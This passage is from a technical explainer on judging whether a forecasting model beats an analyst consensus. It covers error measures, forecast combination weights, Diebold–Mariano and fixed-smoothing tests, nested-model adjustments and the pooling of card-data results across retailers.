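| Year 6 Q1 | 137 | 134 | 3 | 131.5 | 5.5 | Consensus |
| Year 6 Q2 | 139 | 136 | 3 | 140.5 | −1.5 | Model |
| Year 6 Q3 | 136 | 135 | 1 | 136.5 | −0.5 | Model |
| Year 6 Q4 | 170 | 168 | 2 | 170.5 | −0.5 | Model |

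The model is closer than the consensus in five of the eight quarters (62.5%), but its RMSE is 3.3 million against 2.4 million for the consensus, a relative RMSE of 1.38. The consensus also has the lower mean absolute error, with a ratio of 1.17, but the model has the lower median absolute error, with a ratio of 0.60. The model is usually a little closer than the consensus but occasionally much further away. A company that can absorb errors of 3 million but not 5 million should prefer the consensus.

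The consensus in this example is also 2 million too low on average. If it had been too low by the same amount in earlier years, the forecaster could have added 2 million to each consensus forecast from the start of year 5. The consensus RMSE would then have been 1.3 million, and the model would have been more accurate in only one quarter. The model's high win rate comes almost entirely from the bias in the consensus.

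This bias affects the hit rate even more. The growth model predicts the direction correctly in five quarters, but always predicting that revenue would beat the consensus would have been correct in seven.

Van Eijk and Ghosh report average hit rates of 79% to 82% for three ways of reweighting analysts' forecasts, compared with 39.7% for the naive forecast and 28.1% for the seasonal naive forecast. These two forecasts are weak benchmarks because, for a growing company, they usually fall below the consensus and so predict a miss. Predicting a beat every time would be a better benchmark. For 17 of the 23 companies, their Bayesian method and one version of another method had identical hit rates, as would happen if both almost always predicted a beat. For Salesforce and KLA, every method they tested had a hit rate of 100%.

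An RMSE in dollars calculated across several companies mostly reflects the largest ones, so researchers often use percentage or logarithmic errors. Averaging the quarterly ratios of model error to consensus error works badly, because a ratio can be enormous when the consensus is almost exactly right. It is safer to average each set of errors first and then divide.

### Card data against Wall Street

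Fleder and Shah tested their card-spending model on 34 retailers. According to MIT News, a hedge fund supplied the data, which cover 2015 to 2018. For each of the 306 company-quarters, they estimated the model from the company's other quarters, forecast the omitted one and compared the result with the Wall Street consensus.

| Measure | Card-data model | Consensus | Model relative to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
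| RMSE | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| Median absolute error | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| Quarters closer to the outcome | 175 | 131 | 57.2% win rate |

The model beat the consensus on all three measures, and its only information about the companies was card spending and past reports. The gain is larger for RMSE than for the median error, so the model probably gained most by avoiding some of the largest misses.

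The RMSE also depends heavily on one company, whose nine errors Fleder and Shah print. If the errors are percentages of revenue, as the discussion of the table implies, this company accounts for about half of the model's total squared error and 38% of the consensus's. Without it, the RMSEs would be roughly 1.9 for the model and 2.6 for the consensus, and the model's advantage would increase from 16% to about a quarter. The win rate depends less on this company, which contributes only nine of the 306 comparisons. Fleder and Shah report that the win rate is statistically significant, though that depends on how independent the quarters are.

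A more serious problem is that the model's training data included later quarters, which the analysts did not have. With nine quarters per company and one left out, an average of four of the eight training quarters came after the quarter being forecast. For the earliest quarter, all eight did.

Later quarters are particularly useful for estimating what fraction of sales the cards capture. Suppose the fraction rises steadily from 1.00% in the first quarter to 1.40% in the ninth. In the fifth quarter it is 1.20%, which is also the average of the other eight quarters, so leave-one-out estimates it exactly. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first four quarters, which average 1.075%. Dividing the fifth quarter's card spending by that fraction would overstate revenue by 12%. If the true fraction was stable, leave-one-out's advantage would be much smaller. A rolling test would show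 how large the advantage is, but starting each company with four training quarters would leave only 170 forecasts.

Fleder and Shah do not give the date of the consensus in the two-page conference version of the study. The model can use card spending up to the end of the quarter, so a consensus from early in the quarter would put the analysts at a disadvantage. According to MIT News, the analysts had access to any available data, but that helps them only if their forecasts are as recent as the model's data.

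The model's advantage may also have shrunk since 2018 as analysts have adopted similar data. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, find that such data make analysts' short-term forecasts more informative and their long-term forecasts less so. A card-data model tested today would therefore probably be measured against a more informative consensus for the current quarter.

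### CAME and company guidance

In their 2026 study of 12 technology companies, Wu and colleagues use a statistical forecast based on past revenue and, where available, company guidance as the main benchmark for their revenue forecasts. They do not compare their forecasts with an analyst consensus. Their system, CAME, adjusts the statistical forecast using its errors in similar past quarters and evidence that a language model has extracted from filings and earnings calls.

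Across all 336 company-quarters, CAME had an average error of 5.9%, compared with 7.0% for the statistical forecast and 6.6% for a language model given past revenue and guidance. These are percentages of the average of forecast and outcome. The benefit depended on what the company had disclosed:

| Guidance on the quarter's revenue | Company-quarters | Statistical forecast | CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
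| A figure or range | 165 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Qualitative or indirect | 65 | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| None | 106 | 14.4% | 8.6% |

CAME improved the forecasts most when the company had given no guidance. Analysts read the same filings and listen to the same calls, so their consensus might capture much of this gain. The results show that company documents contain useful information beyond past revenue, but not whether CAME would beat analysts.

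Wu and colleagues controlled timing more strictly than the card-data study did. They used only documents released by each forecast date and fixed the method before testing it on each company's last eight quarters. Its average error in those quarters was 3.8%, compared with 4.7% for the statistical forecast. The language model may still have memorized some outcomes in training. For the language-model benchmarks, Wu and colleagues removed company names from the prompts, but they acknowledge that the financial details could still identify a company.

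### What a model can add to the consensus

A model can be useful without beating the consensus if the two make different mistakes. To check this, a forecaster can estimate the regression

outcome − consensus = a + w × (model − consensus) + error

If the model forecasts 5 million above the consensus and w is 0.3, the combined forecast is the consensus plus 1.5 million plus a. When w is between 0 and 1, it is the model's weight in a weighted average of the two forecasts. If the true w is 0, the model adds nothing to the consensus, and the consensus is said to encompass the model. If w is 1 and a is 0, the model's own forecast is the best one.

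The intercept a corrects a constant bias in the consensus, and leaving it out can be misleading. For the invented company, the regression without an intercept gives a w of 0.24, so the growth model appears to improve the consensus. With an intercept, w is −0.06 and a is 2.1 million. The model seemed useful only because the consensus was too low on average and the model's forecasts were higher.

When both forecasts are unbiased, the best weight depends on their relative accuracy and the correlation between their errors. If the model's RMSE is k times that of the consensus and the errors have a correlation of r, then

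best w = (1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk)

This is positive whenever r is less than 1/k. A model with an RMSE 20% higher than the consensus can therefore improve the consensus if the correlation between their errors is below 0.83. Card data may meet this condition because a card panel and a group of analysts have different sources of error. A regression on past revenue may not, because analysts already know that history.

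Scherrmann and Elsas cite a 2018 study by Ball and Ghysels in which analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings were systematically less accurate alone than when combined with time-series forecasts. The time-series models used share returns, volatility and oil prices as well as company accounts. Even without the analysts' forecasts, these models were more accurate than the analysts, so the study does not directly test whether adding a model less accurate than the analysts can improve on their forecasts.

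Asking a language model to revise the consensus does not guarantee an improvement. When Wang and colleagues had their 13 models adjust the analysts' mean instead of forecasting EPS directly, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the average error also rose. They applied each adjustment in full (w = 1). Regressing past surprises on past adjustments would show how much of each adjustment to keep.

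### Estimated and equal weights

With a short record, estimating w can lose more accuracy than combining the forecasts gains. The table shows how far the expected MSE of the combined forecast is below or above that of the consensus alone. It assumes a model with an RMSE 20% above that of the consensus, and errors that are unbiased, normal and independent from quarter to quarter. The estimated weights come from the regression without an intercept.

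| Error correlation | Best w | Best w known | w estimated, 20 quarters | w estimated, 8 quarters | w fixed at ½ | w fixed at ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −24% | −20% | −11% | −21% | −21% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −13% | −8% | +2% | −9% | −12% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −3% | +2% | +13% | +3% | −3% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.3% | +5% | +16% | +9% | +1% |

With eight quarters of data, estimating the weight helps only if the errors are weakly correlated. Even with 20 quarters, a fixed weight of 0.25 on the model does better than an estimated weight in every row. Equal weights work well when the two forecasts are about equally accurate, but here they give the weaker model too much influence once the correlation reaches 0.7. A forecaster who expects the model to be somewhat less accurate than the consensus could reasonably fix its weight at 0.25 before the test.

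Estimating separate weights for the analysts within a consensus is harder still. Van Eijk and Ghosh used windows of 12 quarters, and their Cisco example had ten analysts to weight. Minimising squared error gave one analyst all the weight in three of five versions. Two other methods kept every weight near 10%. One was a Bayesian model whose prior made every set of weights equally likely. The other directly maximised the win rate, but its search started from equal weights and may not have moved far from them.

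Across the 23 companies, minimising squared error beat the plain consensus 61% of the time on average, the Bayesian model 63% and maximising the win rate 69%. For Cisco, the last two methods changed the weights so little that most of their effect must have come from the intercept, which raised the forecast by roughly 1%. That fits Ban and Mansour's finding that correcting analysts' biases improves a consensus much more than ranking their skill.

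## Deciding whether the difference is more than luck

Over any set of quarters, one of two forecasts will almost always have the lower error, even if they are equally good in the long run. Diebold gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey of economists and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey did better in that sample, but judging whether it would do better again also requires knowing how much the gap between their errors varies from quarter to quarter.

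### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard test dates from a 1995 paper by Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It uses the same loss differential as White's test, the benchmark's loss minus the model's, and the null hypothesis is that its true mean is zero. For n forecasts made h quarters ahead, the statistic is

DM = (mean loss differential) / √(v / n)

v = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1})

where γ₀ is the variance of the loss differential and γⱼ is its covariance with its own value j quarters earlier, each calculated with a divisor of n. The original test treats a DM beyond ±1.96 as significant at the 5% level. For forecasts one quarter ahead, v is simply γ₀, on the reasoning that good one-quarter-ahead forecasts leave no pattern in their errors.

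The test assumes that the loss differential has a constant mean, a finite variance, and correlations that depend only on how far apart two quarters are. It can compare a regression with a consensus because it makes no assumptions about how the forecasts were made.

In short samples the test finds too many differences, partly because it treats v as known. An estimate from a handful of quarters is often too low, which inflates DM. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two changes. The forecaster multiplies DM by

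√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher critical value than the normal. At a horizon of one quarter, the corrected statistic is the ordinary t-statistic for a mean. With nine independent, normal loss differentials and no true difference, the original test gives a significant result about 10% of the time, and the corrected one 5%.

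### Nine quarters of card-data forecasts

Fleder and Shah print the absolute errors of their card-data model and the Wall Street consensus for one company, as percentages.

| Quarter | Consensus error | Model error | Loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 22.4 | −6.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.1 | −7.6 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 18.4 | −6.6 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
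| 7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |

The mean differential is 0.78 percentage points in the model's favour. With a divisor of n, the standard deviation is 7.17, so DM is 0.78 / (7.17/3), or 0.33. Multiplying by √(8/9) gives a corrected statistic of 0.31, far below the critical value of 2.31. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 77% of the time. With squared errors, the statistic is 0.16.

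### How many quarters it takes

A test's power depends on the ratio of the true mean gain to the standard deviation of the loss differential. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires approximately

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation / mean gain)²

For this company, the sample standard deviation (divisor n − 1) is 7.60, so the ratio is about 0.10. If that were the true ratio, the test would need about 750 quarters, or 187 years. The table shows how many quarters other ratios would require, with a small allowance for estimating the standard deviation.

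| Mean gain / standard deviation | Quarters for 80% power | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 787 | 197 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3 |

The figure of 750 is very uncertain because it depends on the estimated gain. If the card model's true gain were 3 points, about 50 quarters would be enough. For nine quarters to be enough, the true gain would have to be about 8 points, which would leave the model with an average error of less than 2%.

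The difference is again easier to detect when the two forecasts' errors are correlated with each other. If the errors are normal and one forecast's true MSE is 20% lower than the other's, the test needs about 640 quarters when the errors are independent, but only about 135 when their correlation is 0.9.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the card model's true advantage were 0.78 points, a test on nine quarters would be significant about 6% of the time. To reach significance, the measured gain would have to be at least 5.8 points, more than seven times the true one. Reporting only the significant gains from short tests will therefore greatly exaggerate them.

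### Pooling companies

A single company may never provide enough quarters to tell skill from luck, but comparisons can be pooled across companies. Fleder and Shah's model won 175 of 306 comparisons across 34 companies. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the expected number of wins would be 153 and the standard deviation √(306 × ¼), or 8.75. The model won 22 more than expected, which gives a z-statistic of 22 / 8.75, or 2.5, and a p-value of about 1.2%.

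The comparisons are probably not independent, though, because the companies share the same economic conditions. If a shift from cash to cards in one quarter makes card spending look too strong, the model may be wrong about many of them at once. When the wins of k companies in the same quarter have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With 34 companies and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.65. Dividing z by √2.65 reduces it to about 1.5, which gives a p-value of 12%. Even a correlation of 0.02 would reduce z to below 1.96.

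Adding companies cannot solve this problem, because the shocks they share would not average out. With a correlation of 0.05 between companies and nine quarters of data, a win rate of 57.2% would give a z of only 1.93 even with infinitely many companies. Adding quarters would help much more.

Clustering by quarter treats all the results from one quarter as a single observation, so the forecaster does not have to guess the correlation among them. In an invented example, the model's 175 wins are spread over nine shared quarters as 27, 14, 22, 13, 24, 18, 23, 15 and 19. Their mean is 19.4, compared with 17 expected by chance, and their standard deviation is 4.9, compared with 2.9 for independent coin tosses. The t-statistic is (19.4 − 17) / (4.9/3), or 1.5, which is below the critical value of 2.31 for eight degrees of freedom. The same method works for the average loss differential in each quarter,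 which also takes account of the size of the misses. For this, losses must be on a common scale across companies, such as percentage errors.

Clustering by quarter assumes that different quarters are independent. This assumption can fail if the model misestimates the share of a retailer's sales that the cards capture, since the error would affect all nine of that retailer's forecasts. If the correlation within each company were also 0.05, z would fall slightly further, to 1.4.

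### Correlation between quarters

At a horizon of one quarter, the test's variance estimate leaves out all covariances between loss differentials, and the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction does not account for them. By the earlier formula for correlated quarters, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring loss differentials makes the true variance of their average about three times the estimate. Two equally good forecasts would then differ "significantly" at the 5% level about 26% of the time, even in a large sample.

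Correlation between neighbouring differentials is common when the benchmark is crude, like the seasonal naive forecast, whose errors overlap. Over years 5 and 6, the growth model's advantage over the seasonal naive forecast in squared error was −11, 34, 79, 139, 139, 34, 49 and 49. The corrected statistic is 3.4, above the critical value of 2.36. But neighbouring differentials have a correlation of 0.36, so the true p-value is probably higher than the one the test gives.

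The obvious remedy is to include more covariances in v, but each is a noisy estimate. At longer horizons, the original formula can make v negative, and the statistic then cannot be calculated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse show in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* (2017) that this happens frequently in samples of realistic size.

### Fixed-smoothing tests

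Fixed-smoothing tests include more of the correlation when estimating v and raise the critical value to allow for the extra noise. Standard theory assumes that, with enough data, the estimate of v settles on the true value. Fixed-smoothing theory keeps the amount of averaging fixed as the sample grows, so the estimate stays random, and the critical value reflects that randomness.

The fixed-b version gives the covariances weights that fall steadily to zero at a distance of M quarters. With b = M/n, the 5% critical value is

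1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

For 40 quarters and M = 6, b is 0.15 and the critical value is 2.41.

The fixed-m version measures how strongly the loss differential follows slow waves. For wave j, which repeats j times over the sample, the forecaster calculates

Sⱼ = (1/n) × {[Σ dₜ cos(2πjt/n)]² + [Σ dₜ sin(2πjt/n)]²}

and averages the first m values to estimate v. Slow waves matter most because they don't cancel out in an average over a short sample. The critical value comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

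A common choice for m is the cube root of n, rounded down, which is 2 for eight quarters. For the growth model and the seasonal naive forecast, S₁ is 6,801 and S₂ is 1,800, so v is about 4,301. Dividing the mean gain of 63.75 by √(4,301/8) gives a statistic of 2.75, just below the critical value of 2.78 with four degrees of freedom. So although the seasonal naive forecast's MSE is more than six times the growth model's, eight quarters provide only borderline evidence of a real difference. A forecaster can still be confident that the growth model is better, because the company has grown in every quarter of the record and the seasonal naive forecast assumes no growth.

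Raising m or lowering M increases the test's power but also its false positives. *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* compared several remedies in simulations and found that the fixed-m test offered the best combination of false-positive rate and power for forecasts several periods ahead.

### Professional forecasters against a random walk

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, used both versions to recheck how the median forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters compare with the naive forecast, which they call a random walk. The forecasts covered US output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, for the current quarter and each of the next four. That gives 20 comparisons for each period. The table shows how many favoured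 the survey at the 5% level.

| Period | Quarters | Original test | Fixed-b | Fixed-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 | 120 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| 1987–1996 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 1997–2006 | 40 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2007–2016 | 40 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

For the current-quarter unemployment forecast in 2007–2016, the original test overstated the evidence for the survey. Its statistic of 2.83 appeared to be strong evidence, but the loss differential had a correlation of 0.67 between neighbouring quarters, mostly because the random walk kept missing in the same direction. The fixed-b statistic was 1.81 and the fixed-m statistic was 1.57, neither significant even at the 10% level.

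Coroneo and Iacone tested the European Central Bank's survey forecasts of growth and inflation one, two and five years ahead, using only 44 quarters from 2006 to 2016. Three of the six comparisons were significant at the 10% level with the original test, one with fixed-b and none with fixed-m. Eleven years contain only two non-overlapping five-year periods, so no test could have provided much evidence about the five-year forecasts.

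Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the surveys' predictive ability was "partially spurious". This fairly describes the original test's results, but the economists may still have been better than a random walk. Nearly all the statistics still favoured the US survey, and a test on 40 quarters can easily miss a real advantage. The evidence for the survey is weaker than it looked, especially after 1996. The table's results are also not corrected for the number of tests.

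### The ForeComp simulations

Shin and Schor's *ForeComp* (2026) presents a free R package for these tests and reproduces all of Coroneo and Iacone's results. Its main example is the survey's current-quarter forecast of output growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The critical values below follow from each test's formula.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
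| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Weighted covariances, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Weighted covariances, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Fixed-m | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Cosine waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The third and fourth tests use almost the same statistic and differ mainly in the critical value. The last test splits the 40 quarters into five consecutive blocks, averages the loss differential in each block and runs a t-test on the five averages. This method applies clustering to time periods, and a forecaster can do it by hand.

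Shin and Schor also simulated forecasts that were equally accurate on average, with loss differentials that stayed correlated well beyond the forecast horizon. The table shows how often four of the tests found a difference at the 5% level with 25 test forecasts, averaged over four settings.

| Test | 1 period ahead | 3 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 7% | 12% | 35% |
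| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Weighted covariances, normal critical value | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| Fixed-b | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The simple correction is adequate in this design for forecasts one quarter ahead. It becomes unreliable at long horizons, where even fixed-b gives somewhat too many false positives. The correlation in these simulations was spread thinly over many periods. The simple correction also fails at short horizons when neighbouring loss differentials are as strongly correlated as in the unemployment example.

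The tests can easily miss a real difference in a short sample. In one set of simulations, a forecast of zero had a true MSE about 3% lower than an average of the last 25 values at a horizon of one period. With critical values adjusted to give every test the same false-positive rate, the tests detected this difference only 9% to 13% of the time with 75 test forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, most detected it 70% to 80% of the time. The fixed-smoothing tests had about as much power as the others after this adjustment, so the original test's extra significant results in short samples come mostly from its false positives.

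### When a model contains its benchmark

The seasonal naive benchmark is the growth model with growth set to zero. Models are called nested when one is a special case of the other, and nesting complicates the test. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that if the smaller model is correct, the larger one still has to estimate coefficients whose true values are zero, which adds noise to its forecasts and raises its expected MSE. Equal MSEs are therefore evidence for the larger model, but the Diebold–Mariano test would give no evidence either way.

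Clark and West's adjustment removes the expected cost of the noise. If the benchmark forecasts f₁ and misses by e₁, and the larger model forecasts f₂ and misses by e₂, the adjusted loss differential is

e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²

which equals 2 × e₁ × (f₂ − f₁). The test therefore checks whether the larger model tends to move the forecast in the direction in which the benchmark turns out to be wrong. According to Clark and West, comparing the resulting statistic with normal critical values gives slightly fewer false positives than intended, though that result relies on large samples.

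The growth model's forecast is always 7.5 million above the seasonal naive one, so the adjustment adds 7.5², or 56.25, to every loss differential. This raises the mean from 63.75 to 120 and the t-statistic from 3.4 to 6.5. The larger statistic is strong evidence that the company is growing, but it overstates the evidence that a forecaster who has to estimate the growth rate will have a lower error than the seasonal naive forecast.

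Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that forecasters usually care about the second question. They compare forecasting methods, each made up of a model, an estimation procedure and a training window. The weak third predictor in the earlier 20-row regression, for example, had a real effect but was better left out. With enough test quarters, and coefficients always estimated from 20 rows, Clark and West's test would detect the effect, while Giacomini and White's would show that the smaller model forecasts better.

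Giacomini and White's framework allows nested models because it assumes a training window of limited length, so the estimation noise never disappears. In its simplest form, the test is the Diebold–Mariano test, interpreted differently. A forecaster choosing between a regression and a consensus forecast for next quarter should generally use this version.

Giacomini and White also ask whether anything known today predicts which method will do better next quarter. To test this, the forecaster regresses the loss differential on information available when the forecasts were made, such as whether the economy was in recession. The regression could show that a card-data model beats analysts only when sales are changing quickly, which an average over all quarters would hide. But it adds at least one coefficient to estimate from the same few test quarters.

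### A test for short-lived advantages

The ordinary test also works poorly when a model's advantage comes and goes. If the model is better in one year and worse in the next, the gain and loss can cancel out. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that a changing mean inflates the estimated variance, because the estimate treats the change as noise. In large samples, this nearly eliminates false positives but can also reduce the test's power.

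In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) look for short-lived advantages by averaging the loss differential over a short moving window and testing the largest average. The critical value comes from extreme value theory and accounts for the search over windows. Because the window is short compared with the training sample, noise in the estimated coefficients has little effect on the result. The test therefore compares the underlying models even when the forecasters have not disclosed how they estimated them.

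Estimation noise can badly distort the Diebold–Mariano test when the test is used to compare underlying models. In simulations with 50 training rows and 50 test forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test wrongly showed a significant difference between two equally good models 33% of the time when they were estimated by instrumental variables (a method for predictors that are correlated with the error). The robust test did so 8% of the time. The rates were 15% and 4% with lasso and ridge forecasts, and 6% and 3% with ordinary least squares, so the problem mostly affects other estimation methods.

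The robust test does not suit 20 or 40 quarters of data. The smallest test sample that Demetrescu and colleagues simulated had 50 forecasts, for which their rule gives a window of three. For eight or nine quarters, the rule gives a window of one, so the test would only check whether the single largest loss differential is unusual. When simulated volatility rose sharply near the end of the series, even the version designed for changing volatility had a false-positive rate of 12% to 13% with 50 forecasts. The test is more useful for long macroeconomic records, where it indicated that professional forecasters beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and were about equally accurate in calmer periods.

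### Acting on a result that is not significant

Two forecasts may differ in accuracy even when the test result is not significant. A confidence interval makes this clearer than a p-value because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data. For the company with nine quarters, the 95% interval runs from 5.1 points in favour of the consensus to 6.6 points in favour of the card model. If the card data are worth buying only when they reduce the average error by at least 2 points, the interval includes both values that would justify the purchase and values that would not.

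A short test can rarely establish that the forecasts are practically equal either. To show this, the forecaster has to choose a margin and check that the whole interval for the difference, conventionally a 90% interval, lies inside it. With a margin of 1 point and this company's standard deviation, this would take almost 160 quarters of data, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

The forecaster still has to choose a forecast for next quarter. If the model and the benchmark are both free and there is no other information, the one with the lower average error is the better guess, even if the difference is not significant. Requiring significance makes sense when switching is expensive or when there was already good reason to trust the benchmark.

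A prior distribution expresses such reasons as numbers. Suppose that, before seeing any results, a sceptical forecaster thinks the card model's true advantage over the consensus is most likely zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The nine quarters give an estimate of 0.78 points with a standard error of 2.53. If both distributions are normal, the weight on the data is

1² / (1² + 2.53²) = 0.13

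so the updated estimate of the advantage is 0.1 points. The probability that the card model is better rises from 50% to about 54%, hardly enough to justify paying for the data.

The pooled results are more informative. Suppose the same forecaster starts with an expected win rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If results for companies in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.05, the observed win rate of 57.2% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. The forecaster's updated estimate is then 52%, with about an 80% probability that the true rate exceeds 50%. If the comparisons were independent, that probability would be 97%. An 80% chance may justify giving the card model some weight alongside the consensus, but an expected win rate of 52% would probably not justify replacing the consensus.
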